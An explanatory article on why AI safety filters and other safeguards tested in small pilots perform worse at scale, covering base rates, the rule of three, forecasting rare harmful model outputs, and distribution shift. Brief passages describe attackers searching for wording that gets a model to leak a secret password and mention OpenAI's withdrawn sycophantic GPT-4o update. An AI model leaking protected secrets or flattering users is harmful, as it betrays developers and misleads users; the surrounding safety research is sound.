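# Why safety practices validated on small deployments decay when usage grows

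## What a pilot shows about a safeguard, and what growth changes

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or catch harm. In artificial intelligence (AI) products, common safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, alerts that prompt staff to review something, rules that require human approval before an action goes ahead, and tests that a system must pass before release. Organisations usually try out a new system and its safeguards with a few users first, in a pilot. Many then follow a staged rollout, releasing the system to successively larger groups and deciding before each expansion whether to continue. They can also withdraw a release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days.

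In both pilots and staged rollouts, people treat a safeguard's record with a small group as evidence of how it will perform with a large one. It is some evidence, but usually weaker than the people running the pilot hope.

Suppose a company launches a chatbot for everyday advice. Some users will write that they intend to hurt themselves, and the company wants a person to see those conversations. A filter therefore scans every conversation and flags the worrying ones, and a staff member reads each flagged conversation and decides whether to step in. The pilot has 1,000 users, who each have ten conversations a week. Later, the chatbot has 10 million users with the same habits.

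Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous, which in this pilot is one conversation in 2,000. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard catches, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard flags, here 1%. Although the filter flags only 1% of harmless conversations, about 96 of every 100 flags in this pilot are false alarms, because harmless conversations are so much more common than dangerous ones.

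| Each week | 1,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Dangerous conversations | 5 | 50,000 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 4 | 40,000 |
| Dangerous and missed | 1 | 10,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 100 | about 1 million |
| Reading time, at five minutes a flag | under 9 hours | about 87,000 hours |

The filter is identical in both columns. In the pilot it misses one conversation a week, which may well go unnoticed, and one person can read all the flags in about a day. At 10 million users it misses 10,000 a week, and the company needs roughly 2,500 people, each reading for 35 hours, to get through the flags.

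### Two meanings of decay

People use "decay" to describe two different problems with a safeguard. In the first, the failure rate stays the same but the number of failures grows with use, as in the table. In the second, the safeguard itself gets worse. If new users express distress in ways that the filter handles badly, its sensitivity might fall from 80% to 60%, and the company would then miss 20,000 dangerous conversations a week instead of 10,000.

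If the miss rate stays constant, each user is exactly as safe as before, so one could argue that the safeguard hasn't decayed. That may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to try the chatbot. But the company is responsible for the number of people who come to harm, and a rate that was tolerable when it meant one missed conversation a week may not be tolerable when it means 10,000. To get back to one miss a week at 10 million users, the filter would need a sensitivity of 99.998%, which nobody would have required in the pilot.

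The same multiplication applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a pilot of 1,000 users, that would be one or two people. At roughly 800 million weekly users, it was 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news item, and the same share would now be 1.8 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. They count people who need a good answer, not people who got a bad one, but at this scale even a small failure rate would affect many people.

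To tell the two kinds of decay apart, staff have to read a sample of the conversations that the filter let through. Otherwise, the company learns of a missed case only if someone complains or a journalist writes about it, and a famous product attracts more complaints and press coverage. Reported failures per user can therefore rise while the filter performs as before, or stay flat while the filter gets worse.

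### What growth changes

More users, with everything else equal, would produce only the constant-rate kind of decay. In practice everything else isn't equal, and at least five things move when a system spreads:

- The number of cases goes up, so rare failures start to appear. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not turn up in a ten-week pilot with 100,000 of them. At 100 million conversations a week, it happens about 100 times a week.
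- The case mix changes, that is, the kinds of users and requests and their proportions. Roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names, as the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported; by July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 52% of users with a classifiable name had a typically feminine one, and adoption was growing over four times faster in the poorest countries than in the richest. A filter that engineers tuned on the early crowd has to cope with the later one.
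- The share of alerts that are real, or alert precision, can fall even if the filter stays the same. Suppose the newcomers are less often in danger, so that prevalence drops from one conversation in 2,000 to one in 10,000. Then fewer than one flag in 100 is real, where in the pilot it was about four.
- The load on each reviewer grows unless the company hires in step with use. Either each person reads faster or the flagged conversations wait longer. Work also arrives in surges, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 brought Waymo's remote staff a spike of requests from its driverless cars.
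- Attackers take an interest. Hardly anyone gains by working out which wording slips past a filter that protects 1,000 people. Once 10 million people use the system, a trick that works is worth finding and worth sharing, and a single discovery can then cause thousands of failures at once.

Whether these changes make a given safeguard worse, and by how much, has to be measured. A change in the mix of cases could even improve the safeguard's performance if the new users write more plainly than the old ones did.

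### How pilot results fared in other fields

Economists have measured what happens when small trials expand to wide use more carefully than most software companies have, though they studied social programmes rather than safeguards. Two of their studies are useful here because they find different causes for similarly disappointing results.

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a well-timed reminder, without a ban or financial incentive. Many governments now have "nudge units" that design and test nudges. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges from academic journals with those of two large nudge units in the United States. The journal sample had 26 trials, with 74 nudges and about 505,000 people. The unit sample had 126 randomised trials, with 241 nudges and over 23 million people. The units had kept records of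 every trial they ran, including failures, so selective publication could not bias their results.

On average, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting vaccinated, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in the nudge units' trials.

Most of this gap seems to come from selective publication. The typical journal trial gave each nudge to 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the typical nudge-unit trial. With 484 people, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is 2 points, such a trial will reach statistical significance mainly when luck has inflated its estimate. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result, so inflated estimates were more likely to reach print.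 After correcting for this, they put the average effect of the journal nudges at 3.9 points. That is 4.8 points lower than the uncorrected average, which closes about two thirds of the 7.3-point gap.

Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. Academic researchers more often approached people in person or rearranged the options they saw, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The units' staff also worked under tighter constraints. In a survey for the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) asked how close each trial came to the design its makers had wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most academic authors answered 4 or 5, and the nudge units typically answered 3.

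The exact split is uncertain. The corrected figure of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the true value could plausibly be almost anywhere from zero to 7.6, and the 2020 version found that publication bias could account for the whole gap. The nudge units also weren't repeating the journals' experiments. The evidence does seem solid that a collection of small, successful trials inflated people's expectations. The median academic whom the two economists surveyed predicted an effect of 4 points for the nudge units, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95.

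The same thing can happen inside one company with no journal involved. Suppose the chatbot's makers try ten filters on a few hundred conversations each and keep the one with the best score. Part of that score is luck, so the score will drop when the filter runs on millions of conversations. The filter was never as good as its pilot score, but the drop would look like decay to someone tracking the results.

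Selective publication can't explain the Kenyan result, because one experiment tested the small-scale version and the government version side by side. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied contract teachers, whom schools hire for short terms at well below civil-service pay. Earlier trials, mostly run by charities, had found that such teachers improved children's learning. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, each school in the second got one through the Ministry of Education on identical terms, and schools in the third got none. The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011.

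Test scores in the charity's schools rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to schools with no extra teacher. In the ministry's schools they rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The large gap between these results depends on adjusting for schools' starting scores, which were higher in the ministry's schools. Without that adjustment, the effects are nearly equal, at 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, though Bold and colleagues give good reasons for preferring the adjusted figures.

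The same contract produced little under the ministry, although the ministry's teachers were no less qualified. They waited longer for their pay, about three months on average compared with two, and the researchers calculate that one extra month of delay is associated with about a third of the gap in scores. Inspectors also visited fewer of the ministry's schools (85% compared with 96%). Bold and colleagues attribute both problems to the way the Kenyan government worked, and would expect them in a small government programme too.

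A further cause was the scale of the government's hiring. In October 2010, soon after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The teachers in the trial weren't part of that deal, but 38% of those under the ministry said the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under the charity. A short contract motivates teachers only if they believe it may end. The gap in scores was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no observed contact with the union or the 18,000, and the researchers attribute roughly half of the overall gap to this backlash. All of these shares rest on correlations within a small sample and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

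A pilot with 64 teachers could not have provoked a national strike. This is the closest parallel to a safeguard that attackers ignore until it protects millions of people, because in both cases the size of the programme changes how others behave towards it.

The Kenyan ministry could make the idea work in some forms. Its schools gained 0.53 standard deviations where it combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teacher, though only four schools were assigned to that combination. The national programme then left the training out. American cities have also made limited use of their own trial evidence. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) quotes a study of 30 cities that had tested nudges in 73 trials. They adopted 27% of them, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which. So the first thing to establish about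 a safeguard after growth is whether it is still the one that was tested. The chatbot company's pilot may have relied on an engineer who knew the filter's quirks and read every flag the same afternoon. If contractors with a two-page guide now read the flags, the pilot measured a different safeguard.

### How growth can improve a safeguard

Growth also brings data, money and automation, which improve some safeguards. The invented pilot has only five dangerous conversations a week, too few to learn much about how people in distress write. With 10 million users, there are 50,000 a week. A panel of doctors also costs about the same whether its advice protects a thousand people or a billion, so a large product can afford expertise that a small one can't.

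OpenAI's work on mental health followed this route. It used real conversations to find where ChatGPT's answers fell short, and more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's replies. OpenAI estimates that the resulting GPT-5 update cut answers that did not meet its own guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of conversation. It also built automated tests with over 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, which it can rerun on later models without reconvening the clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time. In a separate comparison, they also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

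Whether an improvement like that outweighs growth depends on how much the product grows. A 65% cut in the failure rate offsets a bit less than a threefold increase in use, and an 80% cut offsets a fivefold increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half between October 2025 and autumn 2026, so if nothing else changed, the weekly number of bad answers should have fallen. The invented chatbot grew ten-thousandfold after its pilot, so an 80% cut would still leave it with 2,000 times as many failures as in the pilot.

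## Working out which failures a small test can rule out

The comparisons above assume that the company knows how often its chatbot fails, but for the rarest and worst failures, it usually knows only that none has turned up so far. Suppose staff read all 10,000 conversations from one week of the pilot and find none in which the chatbot gave one user's private details to another. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be high enough to cause thousands of leaks a day once usage grows.

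### The rule of three

If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

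p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test of n cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of tests that size. For 10,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is 0.03%. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate at that bound would produce 3,000 failures a day.

The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls quickly once failures become rarer than the test is large:

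| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 conversations include a failure | Average failures a day at 10 million conversations | Clean conversations needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1 | 30 million |

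To bound the failure rate at one in 10 million, the company would need 30 million conversations without a failure. The pilot would take almost 58 years to produce that many. The full product would take three days, but the company would then be testing on the public.

It is easy to use the wrong n when bounding a filter's miss rate. Only dangerous conversations count, and the pilot has five of those a week. Even if the filter had caught all 50 dangerous conversations in ten weeks, instead of 80% of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 6%, or 3,000 missed conversations a week at 10 million users. Showing that it misses no more than one in 50,000, or one a week at that scale, would require it to catch 150,000 dangerous conversations in a row. At five a week, that would take more than 570 years. Staff could get there sooner by writing test conversations themselves, but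 the bound would then apply to invented conversations, which may be easier to catch than real ones.

### The same limit in medicine

Drug regulators have worked with this limit for decades. The rule of three appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulatory guidance now uses it to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after approval. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper bound on the frequency, not an estimate of it.

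Companies typically test a new medicine on one or two thousand people. The median was 1,480 for successful British applications between 1987 and 1989, and *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* found only a marginal increase in its later sample. For medicines that people take long term, an international guideline recommends testing 1,000 to 1,500 patients, with at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of 1,480 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 500, or 2,000 of every million who later take the drug. If a harm takes a year to appear and none of the 100 patients treated that long suffers it, its rate could still be 3%.

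Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, and found that 32% had a significant safety problem after approval. *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first of these was 4.2 years. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that these events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved on an accelerated track or close to its deadline.

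Newer counts look worse, partly because they include milder actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Later safety actions affected 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years, but only six drugs received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers treatments for rare diseases, 69% of the drugs had a safety-related label change and 14.5% had a serious one.

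Small trials don't explain all later safety actions. A drug may harm kinds of patients whom the trials excluded, and some actions concern risks that doctors already knew about. Of the 31 orphan drugs with a serious action, 23 had an existing boxed warning strengthened and only eight received a new one. The share of drugs with later safety actions therefore overstates how many dangers the trials missed only because they were small.

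### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Under the rule of three, each conversation either passes or fails, so a near miss counts as a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

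Their method relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a thousand refusals and then a bad answer. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

For a harmless example, take the password game that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used to study the same method. The developer gives a model a secret password and instructs it never to reveal it, and each query is an attempt to get the password out. With 1,000 test queries, the forecast works like this:

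1. Measure each query's elicitation probability. For a fixed output such as a password, the model's own word probabilities give the exact figure, however small. For a vaguer behaviour, testers have to sample many answers to each query and count.
2. Rank the queries and keep the ten highest probabilities. The highest of 1,000 indicates roughly what one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest what one in 100 reaches.
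3. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This stretches out the tiny probabilities so that they fit on one scale with the large ones.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end for many kinds of data.
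5. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the highest score among n queries, and reversing step 3 turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the ten points lie exactly on a line, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million, and the highest is one in 1,000. The forecast is then:

| Number of queries | Highest probability of revealing the password |
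|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | about 3% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 18% (forecast) |

With these numbers, each tenfold increase in queries replaces the probability with its square root; a line with a different slope would raise it to a different power. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no leak, but if 100,000 such queries arrived after release, at least one leak would be more likely than not.

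Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which would be the formula behind the rule of three if every query had the same probability.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. Another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then measured the actual value.

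The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. An underestimate is the more dangerous error, since it can lead a company to release something it should have held back. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates also do harm, because they raise false alarms and send auditors to the wrong places.

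The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large factor could still be a small absolute difference. But a company that makes one forecast for one product can't tell beforehand whether that forecast is one of the bad ones.

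A smaller experiment came closer to the decision a company faces. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a revealing keyword. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time, but a later query did. The forecast flagged 75% of those cases.

Later results on other models are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast (the median over 200 repetitions). Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

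Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 test prompts for these forecasts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test in the Claude experiments, so part of the error may come from the small sample. The direction of the error also depends on what one measures. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 later ones, the forecast was too high on average for four of five other measures, including the length of a reply. Their mathematical analysis explains why forecasts can err in either direction. Random noise tends to push the forecast up, while a rare kind of dangerous prompt that the test missed pushes it down.

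They propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. Their first attempt with real prompts also improved the forecast, but it left the models replying mostly with rows of asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error about threefold and left normal replies intact. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

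### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Even measuring an elicitation probability can take many samples when the failure is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' refusals. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each one 10,000 times.

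To estimate failure rates without sampling so many answers, researchers made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, which fails often, and sampled from that. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial products rarely have.

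Other researchers save effort in different ways. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates test questions where failures cluster. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) shift sampling towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a harmless fault, giving answers that are far too long. They found prompts that produced fairly long answers, varied them, measured what share of the variants produced still longer answers, and repeated the process from those variants. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of the fault, so three steps of 10% each give one in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough. However, the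 prompts came from a mathematical recipe rather than from users, and the estimates changed substantially with the recipe. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will meet the fault. Replaying real conversations, known as deployment simulation, predicts this better, but they note that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

### When the assumptions fail

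The rule of three assumes independent cases, and 10,000 conversations from 1,000 users are not fully independent. If each user's ten conversations all fail or all succeed together, the pilot has only 1,000 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. For partial similarity, survey statisticians divide the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 conversations count as about 1,800 independent ones. The rule also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they recognise only half of the failures they read, the bound doubles. After a substantial change to the model or the filter, the count has to restart, because the earlier conversations tested a different system.

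Both the rule and the forecast also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, which is called distribution shift. Even a change of wording can matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several powers of ten. They could still forecast the worst case among new queries, but this was easier because their random split put rephrasings of the same requests in both the test and deployment sets.

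When Schwarzer and Niekum built the forecast from the mildest kind of query in the password game and tested it on other kinds, the mean squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases. If two queries in every million belong to a new and dangerous kind, the averages hardly change, but a product with 10 million queries a day will receive about 20 of them. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with live queries during deployment, which would help with gradual changes in use.

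Attackers break the assumption deliberately. The Claude experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt, so each query was a fresh draw from a fixed supply. A real attacker who finds a query that works 18% of the time will send it again and look for a better one. In the password game, no query of the mildest kind had more than a 0.7% chance of getting the smallest Qwen3 model to reveal the password. But when the researchers used an algorithm to search for effective wording, they found queries with more than a 50% chance of success for 25 of 40 passwords.

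## Checking whether the pilot's users and cases resemble later ones

Even without attackers, distribution shift can take several forms, which do different damage and call for different checks.

### Three kinds of shift

Take the invented chatbot again, with the filter that catches 80% of dangerous conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones.

New kinds of users and requests may arrive after the pilot, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose everyone in the pilot wrote in English, and the filter catches 80% of dangerous conversations in English but would catch only 50% in Spanish. If a fifth of dangerous conversations are later in Spanish, the filter catches 74% overall, even though it handles each language as before.

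Prevalence can change even if people in danger write the same way as before. If it doubles from one conversation in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the number of dangerous conversations in every 10,000 rises from five to ten. The filter's sensitivity is still 80%, so it catches eight and misses two, where it used to catch four and miss one. Alert precision rises from about 4% to 7%, so a manager who watches only precision will see an improvement while the filter misses twice as many people in danger.

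The link between warning signs and danger can also change, which engineers call concept drift. Suppose that in the pilot, 20 of every 100 conversations that mention wanting to disappear involve real danger. Then a popular song uses the phrase, fans quote it, and the figure falls to 2 in 100. A harmless-looking word can also become a sign of danger if users learn which words bring up a crisis message and start using it as a code word instead.

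A change of language is visible in the product's logs, but detecting a change in prevalence or meaning may require someone to read a sample of conversations and judge which were dangerous.

### How an unchanged filter loses sensitivity

Suppose the company improves its filter until it catches 95% of dangerous conversations that resemble the ones its engineers worked from, and 60% of those that don't. If u is the unfamiliar share of dangerous conversations, the overall sensitivity is

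0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.60 × u = 0.95 − 0.35u

| Unfamiliar share of dangerous conversations | Overall sensitivity | Missed, out of 50,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (pilot) | 91.5% | 4,250 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 7,750 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 11,250 |
| 80% | 67% | 16,500 |

The company misses almost four times as many dangerous conversations in the last row as in the first, although the filter and the number of people in danger are the same.

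The pilot would give little warning of this. Its overall figure of 91.5% looks close to 95%. Ten weeks produce only about 50 dangerous conversations, of which five are unfamiliar. If the filter catches three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to unfamiliar cases runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide for the company to tell yet whether it has a problem.

### Why pilots attract unusual users

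Companies usually pilot a system with staff, volunteers, invited experts or trusted partners, because these people are easy to reach, tolerate faults and report them. But employees are unlikely to confide a personal crisis to a system their employer runs. An expert may recognise a dangerous answer that a novice would follow, so the pilot records no harm from it. A partner who could lose a contract has little reason to look for ways round the safety filter. People who dislike the product also tend to leave early, so data from the later weeks of the pilot come mostly from people who like it.

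Volunteers can differ from other users even in ordinary ways, such as how much they use a product for work. WildChat is a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers collect their chats. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 of its Australian conversations and found that 61.1% were related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide data. Some of that gap may reflect differences between countries rather than the effect of volunteering. The non-toxic version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so it would be a poor test for a filter meant to catch them.

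A sample can also underrepresent work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four countries, reports that work made up 27% of conversations worldwide but only 18.5% in its Indian sample. The Indian users were younger and more of them were students. The two worldwide figures also differ, which is a reason to compare a pilot with later use only when the same method has classified both.

### The Epic sepsis model

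Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Epic's studies at three sites, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

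In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the model, a cohort study that compared its predictions for a group of hospital patients with the patients' later records. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they measured an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right.

In later tests, the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis pooled three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures therefore held for some hospitals but were far too high for others.

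Differences in patients don't explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to how Epic built and tested the original model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises at that moment can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Epic had also judged the scores against a nonclinical definition of sepsis, while outside researchers used clinical ones. A change of definition can lower the measured accuracy even if the patients are the same.

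Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2026 study followed the new version at four health systems, over 227,091 patient visits, starting when each system switched to it. For a fair comparison, the researchers picked a cutoff score at each site that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

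| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alert precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

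Sepsis was more than twice as common among visits at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made Michigan's alerts much more precise. They were less precise because Michigan's false positive rate was about four times as high. With MetroHealth's false positive rate, Michigan's precision would have been about 39%. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model recognises sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, where it is more complicated. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, which had sicker patients and more cases of sepsis that developed in hospital.

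Copying another hospital's cutoff could cause serious errors. Catching 60% of cases at Michigan required a cutoff of 14, so Emory's cutoff of 37 would have caught fewer. Some of the difference in cutoffs may come from the tuning that every site did beforehand, but performance still varied widely after it.

The second version seems to be a real improvement. The four systems kept the original running in the background, so the researchers could score the same patients with both. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%, and the new version did better at every site.

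### How ChatGPT's users and uses changed

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million by August 2024, according to OpenAI figures that Willison (2024) quotes. It had 700 million by the time of OpenAI's 2025 usage study. It had 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item, and 1.2 billion that autumn.

The mix of ChatGPT uses also changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind OpenAI's study, reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70% by mid-2025. Work messages also increased, but more slowly. The shift towards personal use continued through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes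 the next quarter's balance as in line with past trends.

Some of the apparent shift toward personal use may be work moving to accounts that the data don't cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's running statistics, leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding tool. When a company buys business accounts for its staff, their work messages disappear from the count, and the remaining mix looks more personal even if nobody has changed what they ask. That remaining mix is still the relevant one for a safeguard on individual accounts.

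The languages and ages of ChatGPT's users have also shifted. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 over half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country, with rises of more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Requests to make, find or analyse images and other media reached 7.8% of messages, and a text-only filter would miss a danger that appears only in a picture.

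These statistics describe ordinary use, and they can change little while the conversations that a safeguard exists for change a lot. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. That use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

Individual users' behavior also changes over time. In OpenAI's June 2026 data, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A ten-week pilot is too short to show how its users will behave after six months.

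### Safeguards in long conversations

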